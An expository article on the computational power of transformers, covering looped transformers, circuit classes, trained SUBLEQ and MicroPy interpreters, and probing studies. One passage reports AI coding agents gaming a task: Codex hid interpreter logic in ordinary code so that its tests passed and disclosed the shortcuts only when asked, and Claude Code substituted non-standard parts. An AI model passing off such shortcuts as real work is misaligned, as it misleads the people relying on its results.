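- The exponential is at least 0.01, the smallest positive number with two decimal places. More than 10,000 matching tokens then add up to more than 100, the largest number in this format. The total overflows to infinity, and dividing by infinity gives every token a weight of 0, with or without the extra ones.

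In both cases the layer produces the same result for the longer sum as for the shorter one, so the next layer receives matching inputs, and the same argument applies to every layer after it. The model therefore writes the same next token for both sums, and likewise every later token, including the final answer.

The second case depends on how the format handles overflow, and software that computes the total in a more precise format would overflow much later. The proof also requires very long inputs. With two decimal places and a period of 157, it needs about 1.6 million more copies of the repeated term for every layer. The theorem describes behavior in the limit and doesn't explain mistakes on inputs of ordinary length.

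The theorem doesn't contradict Li and Wang either, because their position encoding changes with the amount of memory. The theorem covers a looped transformer with the same kind of attention if its number of passes is fixed, because it is then an ordinary transformer with repeated weights.

Unlimited precision removes the rounding but leaves another problem. The attention scores of a fixed network can't exceed some maximum, so in a text of $n$ tokens no single token can receive more than a share proportional to $1/n$. Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one token moves the output of an $L$-layer network by at most

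$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where $C$ depends only on the network. This shrinks towards zero, but in arithmetic one digit can change the whole answer. A fixed transformer therefore can't keep the right token ahead of its closest rival by any fixed margin. The SUBLEQ machine avoids this because its addresses get longer as $n$ grows, which raises the score of the right column. Whether a fixed transformer with unlimited precision is Turing-complete when it needs no margin is still open.

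Qiao and colleagues recover Turing completeness with a loop outside the network. A finite-precision transformer carries out one step of a Turing machine at a time, and simple tools read and update a memory that can grow. They also tested a version of this method on arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators, and it raised the accuracy of the language model GLM4.5-air from 73% to 83%. The theorem can't explain this improvement, because the expressions are far shorter than the lengths in the proof.

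### Fixed depth and TC0

Even with plenty of memory and precision, a model can take only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to answer. Complexity theorists describe this limit using the depth of circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path.

A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it, however long the input. The number of gates may grow as a polynomial in the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. A gate can have any number of inputs, and some are majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. TC0 includes addition, multiplication, sorting and counting. It also includes the parity task that the ALTA program solved one column at a time, because a circuit can count all the 1s at once.

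Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with fixed depth, about $\log n$ bits of precision and no written intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0. This limit applies even to a transformer with a thousand layers, because its depth doesn't grow with $n$. A looped transformer can exceed the limit if it makes more passes as $n$ grows.

The number of passes doesn't have to increase as fast as $n$, even for some problems that look completely sequential. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups and someone makes eight swaps. The obvious method follows the ball through all eight. But each swap can also be written as a function that gives the new position of a ball from position 1, 2 or 3. Swapping the first two cups is 213, because a ball at 1 moves to 2, a ball at 2 moves to 1, and a ball at 3 stays. Two functions in a row make another function of the same kind, so neighbouring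 pairs can combine at the same time:

```
eight swaps:    213  132  213  321  132  321  213  132
after round 1:    312       231       312       312
after round 2:         123                 231
after round 3:                   231
```

In the first pair, a ball at position 1 moves to 2 and then to 3, so the combined function starts with 3. The final result, 231, means that a ball starting at position 1 ends at position 2, which matches the answer from following it swap by swap. Combining eight swaps takes three rounds, and combining a million takes 20.

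A looped transformer can run this method with the same weights on every pass. Each column stores the function for the stretch of swaps it has combined so far, along with the address of the column just before that stretch. On each pass, it reads the function and address stored in the column at that address, combines the two functions, and replaces its own address with the one it read. This doubles the length of the stretch. Only six functions are possible for three cups, so the feed-forward step can combine two of them with a table of 36 entries.

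The cups are an example of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. A regular language is the set of inputs that such a machine accepts. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a looped transformer can recognise any regular language if its number of passes grows as $\log n$. They proved the same for graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path joins two nodes.

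Doubling also works for graphs. A path of up to eight edges joins two nodes if some middle node is within four edges of both, so each round doubles the maximum length of the paths the network can detect. A network can check every possible middle node at once by using one column for each combination of start, middle and end.

### Blank columns and more passes

Theorists supply those columns by padding the input with blank ones, which add room for parallel work. In another 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out exactly what looped transformers can do with a polynomial amount of padding. With a fixed number of passes, these transformers solve exactly the problems in TC0. With $(\log n)^k$ passes, they solve exactly the problems in TC$^k$, which has the same definition as TC0 except that the circuit's depth can grow as $(\log n)^k$.

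| Number of passes | Problems solved, with enough padding | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | TC0 | Addition, sorting, parity |
| $\log n$ | TC1 | All regular languages, graph connectivity |
| $(\log n)^k$ | TC$^k$ | Problems that speed up greatly with parallel work |
| Polynomial in $n$ | P | Everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

These theorems prove what looped transformers can do, but it is only a conjecture that fixed-depth transformers can't do the same. Constant-depth circuits can track a ball under three cups as they are swapped. With five cups, the problem is as hard as any in NC1, a class that contains TC0 and whose circuits have two-input gates and depth that grows as $\log n$. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most theorists believe, no fixed-depth transformer can track the ball under five cups through arbitrarily many swaps.

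The separation of TC0 from NC1 still appears to be unproved as of early December 2026, although AI models have settled many other questions in complexity theory this autumn. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of circuits that add and multiply numbers. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this implies no separation between classes of ordinary logic circuits. Another of his posts, Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), lists OpenAI's proof that random choices give no extra power to computers with logarithmic memory. That result shows certain classes are equal, so it doesn't help separate TC0 from NC1.

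### Loops compared with written steps

Chain of thought, the other kind of loop, also adds depth. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) proves that a looped transformer can simulate $T$ steps of chain of thought with $T$ passes. On each pass, the looped transformer fills one blank scratchpad column in its table, where the chain-of-thought model would write a token. It could also update many columns in the same pass, but this simulation doesn't use that ability.

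*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) measures how much looped transformers gain by working in parallel. It represents a computation as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges carry results from one operation to the next. Chain of thought evaluates the graph one node at a time, so the number of written steps grows with the size of the graph. A looped transformer evaluates all nodes at the same depth at once, so the number of passes grows only with the depth. For example, combining 1,024 swaps in pairs takes 1,023 operations, but the graph has a depth of only ten.

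The looped transformer needs more weights to do this. In Xu and Sato's construction, the number of weights grows with the number of nodes in the graph, while the chain-of-thought model needs only enough weights to compute one node. Their networks can also differ for every input length. Each pass does more arithmetic because it recomputes every column, whereas a model that writes tokens can store its earlier work and compute only the newest column. Xu and Sato argue that counting steps is still fair if the concern is waiting time, since writing one token at a time leaves much of the hardware idle.

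A short chain of thought adds little to what a transformer can compute. If each step has two possible tokens, $\log_2 n$ steps can produce only $n$ different texts. A circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one the model would have written, so the answer stays within TC$^0$. Xu and Sato repeat this argument to show that $(\log n)^k$ written steps can solve only problems in TC$^{k-1}$. A looped transformer can solve everything in TC$^k$ with the same number of passes, so it is strictly stronger at this length if the two classes differ. With a polynomial number of steps, the two methods are equally powerful, and both can solve every problem in P.

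Xu and Sato also find that chain of thought has an advantage because the model can choose its tokens at random. This lets it estimate the number of solutions to some problems for which an exact count would take far too long, and sample from distributions that a deterministic loop can't. The comparison assumes that the looped transformer has no source of randomness. With random bits in its input, a looped transformer could presumably run similar algorithms, so the advantage seems to come more from randomness than from generating text.

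### Exchanging tokens for passes

In October 2026 Zhou and Lu showed that a model can loop more and write fewer tokens. Their looped transformer runs its block $L$ times for every token it writes. Each pass carries out one step of the simulated queue machine, and the model writes only every $L$th state. Both the number of tokens and the window shrink by a factor of $L$, while the learned weights stay the same.

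A pass can read only what earlier tokens stored on the same-numbered pass, so each symbol must be stored and read on passes with the same number. Suppose $L = 4$ and the queue holds nine symbols. If steps, passes and tokens are all numbered from 0, step 14 happens on pass 2 of token 3, because $14 = 4 \times 3 + 2$. The symbol at the front of the queue comes from eight steps earlier, at step 6, which happened on pass 2 of token 1. The two passes match because eight is a multiple of four, and Zhou and Lu choose all their queue lengths so that the passes match.

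The total number of steps doesn't fall, because the model replaces each token it skips with a pass. $L$ also can't grow faster than the shortest queues. The proof assumes that when the model starts writing, its stored results already contain the right entries. Zhou and Lu don't show that reading an ordinary prompt would produce those entries, and their totals exclude the computation needed to produce them.

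If a trained model worked this way, its visible reasoning could be much shorter than the computation behind it. Zhou and Lu conjecture that such a model would be hard to train when $L$ is large, because ordinary training rewards correct tokens and would give no direct guidance on the hidden steps between them. They report no experiments.

### Suitable weights and trained weights

All these theorems are about which weights exist, which can imply very little about what a model has learned. In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu and colleagues study transformers without feed-forward steps and prove that one with random weights can, with probability 1, simulate any other transformer of a given size. It must be wide enough and receive its input through a suitable embedding, the matrix that converts the input into columns. The embedding acts as the program, and the result also holds for looped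 transformers. By their formula, simulating ten layers with two heads and a width of 64 requires a width of about 327,000 rows. A network can therefore be universal in this sense before any training, so universality alone doesn't show that a model has learned to execute programs.

Theorems with realistic assumptions may still help predict what training can achieve. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a search procedure for solving Sudokus. Models that regularly replaced their text with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept all their text failed once the text passed a certain length. Making those models larger helped with longer texts, as the theorem with growing depth and width suggests. Increasing the precision from 16 to 32 bits, the remedy suggested by the older theorem, made almost no difference.

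This evidence comes from one task. Brösamle and Eckstein also point out that even their more realistic assumptions can be too optimistic, because their construction can recognise any regular language, but transformers are hard to train on finite automata.

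## Training a transformer to execute programs

Training has to find the weights from examples by gradient descent, whereas the designers of the compiled machines calculated them directly. For an interpreter, the examples are at least easy to generate, because a few lines of ordinary code can execute SUBLEQ and produce any number of correct pairs of states before and after execution.

Papailiopoulos (dimitrisp) used pairs like these for the SUBLEQ transformer that he trained in 2026.

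### A trained SUBLEQ machine

The machine has 32 memory cells, each holding a number from −128 to 127. The input has 33 tokens, one for each cell and one for the program counter. Every token is a byte, so the vocabulary has 256 entries. The program and its data share the cells. Each instruction takes three cells, so a program of eight instructions leaves eight cells for data.

The network has six layers, eight attention heads, a width of 256 and 4.9 million weights. Like the 2023 construction, it has no causal mask.

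Each training example is a single step. Suppose the counter points to an instruction that subtracts cell 24 from cell 25, where cell 24 holds 3 and cell 25 holds 5. The target is the same list of 33 tokens, except that cell 25 now holds 2 and the counter points to the next instruction. Most of the examples come from random programs that compute nothing useful. To run a whole program, software outside the network feeds each output back in as the next input.

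Only two of the 33 tokens change in a typical step, so a network that copies its input gets about 94% of the tokens right. To keep training from settling on copying, the loss weighted changed tokens 100 times as heavily as the others, which raised the changed tokens' share of the total weight from 6% to 87%.

The trained network got all of the roughly 3,700 held-out steps right. It then ran about 800 instances of programs whose full executions it had not seen in training, including programs for Fibonacci numbers, multiplication, division and square roots. More than 99.5% of these runs were correct, and the longest correct run computed the square root of 100 in 61 steps.

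Nearly all the errors were copying errors. The network computed the changed tokens correctly every time, but it occasionally altered one of the 30 or so cells that should have stayed the same. The weighting may have contributed, since it counts a mistake in an unchanged cell only a hundredth as much as one in a changed cell. In the hand-written machine, a cell that no address selects keeps its old value automatically.

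Papailiopoulos concludes that width matters more than depth, because a network twice as deep and half as wide did much worse. But that network also had half as many weights (2.4 million), so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of width from the effect of size.

### The attempts that failed

Papailiopoulos's student had also trained on single steps from random states in an earlier attempt, which failed. The group blamed the failure on the enormous number of possible programs and memory contents.

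Ecosyste.ms' *Training-Looped-Transformers*, an index page for a 2023 code repository, describes an attempt of the same kind, possibly the same one. Its network had 16 layers and a width of 1,024, far larger than the one that later worked. The developer trained it on 100,000 pairs in the bit-by-bit layout of the 2023 construction. For each bit, it had to output a number close to the right value, whereas the later network chose one of 256 possible byte values. The developer scaled the targets up to −100 and 100, but this enlarges the error on every bit equally, so it doesn't correct the imbalance between copied and changed values.

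In 2026 Papailiopoulos gave the task to two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. They could train the weights or write them by hand, but the result had to be a genuine transformer. Both began with plain training on single steps and failed.

Codex then moved parts of the interpreter into ordinary code. Its program fetched the instruction and both operands before the transformer ran, applied the jump rule directly, and rounded the result afterwards. This hybrid passed the whole test suite. Papailiopoulos learned the full extent of the shortcuts only when he asked Codex to list them.

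Claude Code wrote the weights by hand. Its first version replaced softmax with a different attention rule and did the subtraction in plain Python. After Papailiopoulos asked whether this was a real transformer, the agent rebuilt it with standard parts and reduced it to four layers, arguing that three would not be enough. This machine has a separate token for each of about 65,000 integers. The same scheme would need more than four billion tokens for 32-bit numbers.

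Papailiopoulos got a trained machine only after he began guiding Claude Code. He suggested splitting numbers into bytes, which he thinks was arguably the main reason training worked, and he twice stopped the agent from changing the attention or moving the program counter outside the network. The agent did the engineering and came up with some of the curriculum, the order in which training moves from easier to harder examples.

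Codex mostly got encouragement to keep trying. It was also working with 24-bit numbers, which go up to about 8 million. In about 36 hours it produced 27 versions. The best of them chose branches almost perfectly, but they wrote wrong values when the numbers were large and still contained hard-coded shortcuts. Papailiopoulos says this is not a fair comparison of the agents.

### Sixty correct steps in a row

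A program fails if any step goes wrong in a cell that matters. If each step is correct with probability $p$ and errors are independent, a 60-step run succeeds with probability $p^{60}$. For 99.5% of such runs to succeed,

$$p = 0.995^{1/60} \approx 0.99992$$

That is 99.992%, or about one error in 12,000 steps. Each step outputs 33 tokens, so the network can get only about one token in 400,000 wrong.

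| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 60 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 55% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 37% |
| 99.992% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 92% |

The single-step test is too small to establish this accuracy. Even with no errors in 3,700 steps, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.08%, at which rate about 5% of 60-step runs would fail. The program runs are better evidence because they contain many more steps, although most runs are probably shorter than 60 steps.

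Small numerical errors don't build up over a run because the software converts the network's output to bytes after every step. For each position, the network scores all 256 possible bytes, and the software keeps only the one with the highest score. If the right byte scores 9.1 instead of the 9.4 it scored in training, and the next best scores 3, the following step still receives the same input. The rounding stage in the 2023 machine does the same job. This conversion also explains why training on single steps can be enough, since a correct state after 60 steps has the same format as a state after one.

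It can't remove an error large enough that the wrong byte is selected. That byte is still a valid input, so later steps compute with it as if it were correct.

### How much the SUBLEQ result covers

The trained transformer counts as an interpreter because the same weights run programs that were not in the training data. There are about $3 \times 10^{79}$ possible inputs, so the transformer can't have memorised them.

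However, the network could have memorised subtraction. Two 8-bit numbers form only 65,536 pairs, and a network of this size could store the answers as a table. The tests show that it generalises to new programs, but not whether it learned a method for subtraction that would extend to larger numbers. Codex's difficulties with 24-bit values suggest that learning such a method is harder.

Multiplication is also a weaker test of whether the transformer can execute unfamiliar programs than Fibonacci, division and square root are, because the training data included single steps from multiplication runs.

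The memory holds at most ten instructions and almost no data. Turkcan's compiled machine has slightly fewer weights but holds 928 instructions. The result comes from a blog post about one successful model, but Papailiopoulos has released the code and trained weights, so anyone can repeat the tests.

### MicroPy: an interpreter that writes out its steps

*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, with a richer language and much longer runs. They designed the language, MicroPy, for the experiment. It has procedures, conditionals, recursion and objects whose attributes a program can change. It has no built-in arithmetic, so programs must represent numbers as linked lists of bits and add them bit by bit.

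The model is a standard decoder-only transformer, meaning it has a causal mask and generates text one token at a time. It has ten layers and 59.5 million weights. It writes out each step of the execution instead of updating a fixed table, so it isn't a looped transformer in the sense of the 2023 paper.

Each execution step either looks something up, such as the value of a variable, or rewrites an expression by a fixed rule. For example, a conditional whose test is true becomes its first branch. There are only a few kinds of lookup and rewrite, so a model that has learned all of them can in principle execute any program that fits in its context window.

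Written steps would soon fill the window. Xu and colleagues avoid this with a method called PENCIL, in which software deletes the working for each part of a calculation once the model has finished it. Suppose `foo` and `bar` both simply return their argument:

```
foo(bar(obj1))
    work out bar(obj1): look up bar, set x to obj1, look up x
foo(obj1)                 the working is gone, the result remains
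    work out foo(obj1): look up foo, set x to obj1, look up x
obj1
```

The length of the text then depends on how much memory a program needs, and no longer on how many steps it takes.

Xu and colleagues trained the transformer on single steps from the execution of randomly generated programs. Random programs rarely produce some situations, such as a lookup inside several nested conditionals and calls. A second generator therefore started from a chosen situation, built a program that reaches it, and kept only that step. Training used about 500 billion tokens and took a week on eight graphics cards.

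They then tested the model on programs written by people, and every token was correct:

| Task | Input sizes | Programs | Steps in the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy bits | 2–10 bits | 9 | 422 |
| Flip bits | 2–10 bits | 9 | 572 |
| Add | 2–10 bits | 9 | 2,365 |
| Multiply | 2–10 bits | 9 | 7,552 |
| Check a solution to a logic puzzle | 2–4 variables | 36 | 628 |
| Solve a logic puzzle | 2–4 variables | 180 | 5,020 |

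In the puzzles, the program has to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. The total is about 225,000 steps without an error, which is far stronger evidence of reliability than the SUBLEQ machine's 3,700 held-out steps.

The 252 programs are six tasks with different inputs, so they are less varied than their number suggests. The longest run is about 60 times as long as the 128-step limit on training programs, but the model carries out a long run as a series of short predictions, as in the SUBLEQ experiment. It didn't have to read unusually long text, since PENCIL kept every test input below 2,200 tokens and training used sequences of up to 4,096.

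Xu and colleagues also trained versions of the model on less complete data. One was trained without examples of very long memory updates. When it had to copy a list of 52 changes, it replaced one object's name with another and got the rest right. The result looked like a normal step, so nothing would have flagged the error. Another was trained without examples of procedures that take no arguments, and it made seven errors in a program that used such a procedure. Adding the missing cases to the training data fixed both problems.

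The model's reliability depends on training data that covers every kind of situation, and here the language's designers knew in advance which situations to include. All the main results come from one training run. The model also has a fixed set of names for objects and attributes, which limits the size of the programs it can read.

### Traces and final answers

Both experiments gave the network the correct state after every step. Training a model only on final answers is harder, because the model must find the steps itself.

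Theory gives a reason to expect a difference between learning from answers and learning from recorded steps. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) cites E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof that no method can eventually identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs alone. Records of what an expert does at each step avoid this barrier, even if they leave out what the expert is keeping in mind. The theorem is about learning all computable functions, so it doesn't prevent a network from learning a particular one, such as addition, from answers.

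Papazov and colleagues used such records to train a much smaller interpreter, which isn't a transformer. It moves around a grid of symbols and reads and writes one cell at a time, like a Turing machine. Its internal state is a list of 15 numbers. When it reads a symbol, it multiplies this list by that symbol's matrix. The controller has 4,335 weights.

The training data consisted of 75 records of an expert controller simulating five Turing machines on inputs of up to five symbols. The trained controller could simulate those machines and five new ones on inputs of up to 500 symbols, the longest tested. One test required more than 15 million correct actions in a row. The controller never has to copy the rest of the grid, so it avoids the main source of errors in the SUBLEQ transformer.

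Papazov and colleagues then ran the trained controller, grouped internal states that lay close together, and turned the groups into a finite-state machine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a proof that this machine correctly simulates every Turing machine with binary inputs, and the researchers checked it. The proof applies to the network itself only if longer runs never lead to behavior outside the extracted machine, which the researchers have evidence for but have not proved.

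More testing couldn't replace such a proof. Papazov and colleagues show that no general method can take two controllers of this kind and calculate a length such that, if the controllers agree on every input up to that length, they agree on all inputs.

### When gradient descent provably learns an instruction

Learning theory can sometimes guarantee the result of training in advance. In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) prove such a guarantee for SBN ("subtract and branch if negative"), a close relative of SUBLEQ. They use two-layer networks without attention, which they treat as infinitely wide in the theory.

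The training examples are small rules, which Back de Luca and colleagues call templates. A template for addition specifies what to do with one pair of bits, for instance that 1 and 1 give 0 and a carry. Adding two 10-bit numbers takes 40 templates, although there are more than a million such pairs.

In the limit of infinite width, a trained network's average output is a weighted sum of the training answers, with weights that depend on how closely the new input resembles each training input. Back de Luca and colleagues encode the templates as vectors at right angles to one another. Each template then either matches part of the input and gets a positive weight $w^1$, or doesn't match and gets a weight $w^0$ that is zero or slightly negative. If an output bit should be 1, exactly one matching template sets it, and the average output is

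$$\mu = w^1 + m\,w^0$$

where $m$ is the number of templates that would also set the bit but don't match. The output is positive as long as $m$ is less than $-w^1/w^0$. For addition, this limit is 4 and $m$ is at most 1. If the bit should be 0, no matching template sets it, so the output is zero or negative. Rounding positive outputs to 1 and the others to 0 therefore gives exactly the right bits.

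A single trained network varies randomly around this average, so the guarantee requires averaging the outputs of many networks before rounding. For addition, the number of networks needed grows with the square of the number of bits. The rounded output of each step becomes the input to the next, much as in the trained SUBLEQ machine.

The theorem proves that gradient descent can learn an instruction set exactly from very few examples. But someone has to break each instruction into templates first, which is a large part of the problem. Papailiopoulos's network received complete states and had to learn which cells mattered. The networks in the theorem also need retraining if the memory grows. The actual networks in the paper's experiment each had 50,000 hidden units and learned only to rearrange bits.

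### Training a loop to do gradient descent

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* that training can lead a looped transformer to carry out several steps of gradient descent. Giannou and colleagues had already set weights by hand to perform this algorithm. The trained network learns only gradient descent, rather than an interpreter that can run different programs.

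The input contains $n$ examples of a linear rule, such as $y = 2x$, and a new $x$ for which the network has to predict $y$. The training data use a different rule each time. The network has one attention layer without softmax or a feed-forward step, and it applies this layer $L$ times. With suitable weights, each pass improves an estimate $w_t$ of the rule:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n} A X\left(y - X^{\top} w_t\right)$$

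The columns of $X$ are the example inputs, $y$ lists their answers, and the matrix $A$ controls the size and direction of the step. Suppose the rule is $y = 2x$, $A = 1$, and the average of $x^2$ in the examples is 0.8. Starting from 0, the estimates of the coefficient are 1.6, 1.92 and 1.984, so each pass removes 80% of the remaining error.

Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the best $A$ is close to the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the inputs typically vary. They also prove that gradient descent with very small steps gets close to this solution, even though tying the weights makes the loss a complicated function of $A$.

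The setup determines much of the result in advance, though. Training can change only $A$ and one vector, $u$. When $u$ is zero, every choice of $A$ gives some form of gradient descent, and the convergence proof starts with $u$ at zero. The network therefore already performs gradient descent when training begins, and training only has to find good steps.

The formula in the theorem about the best weights also requires at least 65,536 examples in the input for two passes, even if each $x$ is a single number, and about 2.4 million for three. With that much data, one step is already very accurate.

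*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), which studies a model that writes out its steps, makes a related criticism. A single layer that takes one step can reach a loss proportional to $1/n$. Gatmiry and colleagues prove an upper bound for their loop that falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so their theorem doesn't establish that looping helps. The loop may well do better than its bound, as the shrinking errors in the example suggest.

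### Short programs and small weights

None of these theorems explains why ordinary training would produce an interpreter, or any other general method, rather than a collection of special cases. One possible reason is that general methods have short descriptions. Weight decay, which developers commonly use to shrink the weights during training, could favor short programs if short programs correspond to small weights.

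*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* proves such a correspondence for looped transformers. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ of a function $f$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If all weights are multiples of a fixed number $\delta$, the smallest weights $\theta$ that compute $f$ satisfy

$$\frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

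The numerator on the left is the sum of the $p$-th powers of the weights' absolute values, so for $p = 2$ it is the sum of squares. The symbol $\sim$ means the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program by listing its nonzero weights. Specifying where each of $k$ nonzero weights goes takes about $\log_2 k$ bits, so the list takes about $k \log_2 k$ bits. The other half builds a network that contains a small interpreter and stores the shortest program in the pattern of its nonzero weights. A program of a million bits needs roughly 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest size.

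The theorem describes the best possible weights but doesn't address whether training finds them. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, using the parity task from their ALTA experiments. They trained a transformer to minimise the number of bits needed to describe its weights and its errors on the training data. For comparison, they started another transformer from weights compiled with ALTA.

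| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | Not measured | 100% | 56% |
| Random | Short description | 2.8 million | 100% | 60% |
| Compiled | Short description | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The compiled solution is more than 3,000 times shorter and works on longer strings, so the objective strongly favors it. But gradient descent didn't find it when starting from random weights. Shaw and colleagues saw the same problem when a much smaller network was trained to copy its input. A short description requires the weights to cluster tightly around a few values, but training produced a single broad cluster.

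Optimisers can find the simpler rule. For binary addition and multiplication, Papazov and colleagues constructed faulty controllers that match the expert on every training-length input but stop too early on longer ones. The faulty controllers need 14 internal states for addition and 38 for multiplication, while the correct ones need 11 and 32. On each task, they trained six controllers large enough to represent the faulty rule, and five of the six worked at the longest lengths tested. Their controllers learned from records of every action, whereas the parity transformers received only the final answer. The architectures also differ, so the two experiments don't show how much of the difference in results comes from the training data.

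## What small trained loops compute at each pass

Training on single steps, as in the SUBLEQ experiment, specifies what the network should do each time it runs, but training on final answers does not. A network that makes eight passes before answering might take one step per pass, do all the work in the last two passes, or use a method without recognisable steps. To find out, researchers can train a small looped transformer from scratch on a task whose correct intermediate results are all known, then examine its state after each pass.

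### Reading a state and changing it

A probe can find a quantity that the network never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that adds three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. It has three hidden values, $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and outputs the middle one. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read $i+j$ perfectly from the first hidden value, which makes it look as if the network adds $i$ and $j$ first and then adds $k$. But changing the 5 to any other number leaves the output at 9.

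In trained networks too, a probe can miss a state that affects the answer or find one that doesn't. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the columns for the objects, but patching those columns no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching the columns did change the answer, although probes found little information about the count there.

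Patching also has a weakness, because it copies the whole state at once. If that state already contains the final answer, the network may output it regardless of what happened at the intermediate steps. The most informative patches use states that can't contain the answer, so the network has to compute it in the remaining passes.

### Following links round a cycle

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained networks to follow links between 16 numbered nodes that form a single cycle. The input lists the links in random order, followed by a question about which node lies a given number of hops from a starting node. If the links include 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, the answer for four hops from node 3 is 9. The training questions cover every length from one hop to 15, but training does not reward the network for going through 11, 6 and 2 on its way to 9.

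They compared a four-layer block that runs eight times with an untied 32-layer transformer. Both have an effective depth of 32, but the looped network has 3.2 million weights and the untied one has 25.7 million. A training run counted as a success if the network got at least 80% of the answers right at every length. The outcome depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights:

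| Learning rate | Looped, successful runs | Untied, successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

At a learning rate of 0.0003, the untied network usually succeeds too, so the task does not require weight tying, despite what the top row alone would suggest. The looped network's main advantage is that it tolerates larger training steps. This tolerance may not come from tying alone, because the looped network also receives a signal that encodes the pass number and starts training with weights that make every layer leave its input unchanged. Three of four runs succeeded without the pass signal. The starting weights could matter most at high learning rates, which is where the gap between the two networks appears.

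The untied network also succeeded in two of five runs at the high learning rate when training rewarded correct predictions at layers 8, 16 and 24 as well as at the end.

On a 16-node cycle, 15 hops forward is the same as one hop backward, so no question needs more than eight steps. Sesodia and colleagues removed this shortcut by repeating the comparison with 32 nodes at a learning rate of 0.0003. Of the three looped runs, one learned questions of up to six hops, one learned only one-hop questions, and one learned none. All three untied runs learned only one-hop questions. The looped network's advantage on longer chains therefore comes from a single run, and neither network came close to learning 15-hop questions.

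### The staircase

To see how the networks reach their answers, Sesodia and colleagues trained probes to read each node of the walk after every layer. They counted a node as readable if the probe's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points higher than that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. This table gives the layer at which each node first became readable in one run of each kind, for questions of four hops:

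| Network | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, learning rate 0.001 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Untied, learning rate 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, with rewards at intermediate layers | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

In the looped network, the nodes along the cycle appear one after another from the second pass to the fourth, a pattern that Sesodia and colleagues call a staircase. The untied network goes through the same nodes in the same order, but compresses the sequence into five layers near the end.

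For eight-hop questions, the number of hops per pass depended on the number of passes. A two-layer block with 16 passes made about one hop per pass and finished by pass 12. A four-layer block with eight passes also made about one hop per pass, although the first hop took two passes and a later pass made two hops. An eight-layer block with four passes made several hops in a single pass.

Sesodia and colleagues compare three networks with the same effective depth of 32, so a network with fewer passes has a deeper block. They conclude that the loop adapts to the number of passes it has. But all three networks reach the answer after roughly 24 to 32 layers, and a fixed number of layers per hop would give much the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to change the number of passes while keeping the block the same.

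The staircase also doesn't appear in every run. One run of the two-layer block answered 99% of the eight-hop questions correctly, but the probes never recovered the nodes at hops 2 to 7. The network either computed its answers another way or stored those nodes in a form the probes couldn't read.

### Does the network use the staircase?

For the patching test, Sesodia and colleagues took two six-hop questions about the same cycle with different starting nodes. They stopped the model after a given pass on one question, replaced its state with the state from the other question (the donor) at the columns where the answer begins, and let it finish. In three of the five runs of the four-layer block, patching after the second pass changed at least 97% of the answers to the donor's. In a fourth run, patching changed all the answers to the donor's only when done after the sixth pass, when the walk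 could already have been over.

The patched state clearly matters, but it might contain more than the current node. Both questions use the same cycle, so the donor's state could also encode the rest of its route.

A harder version of the test uses two different cycles. If the donor's state after two passes means only "at node 6, with four hops left", the patched run should follow its own links from node 6 and reach a node that is usually not the answer to either original question. Only one run in five produced this node more often than chance, and its best rate was 19%, with chance at about 6%. The state works with the cycle it came from but mostly fails with another. In the SUBLEQ machine, by contrast, changing the program counter makes execution continue from the new address in whatever program the input contains.

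### What sets the number of steps per pass

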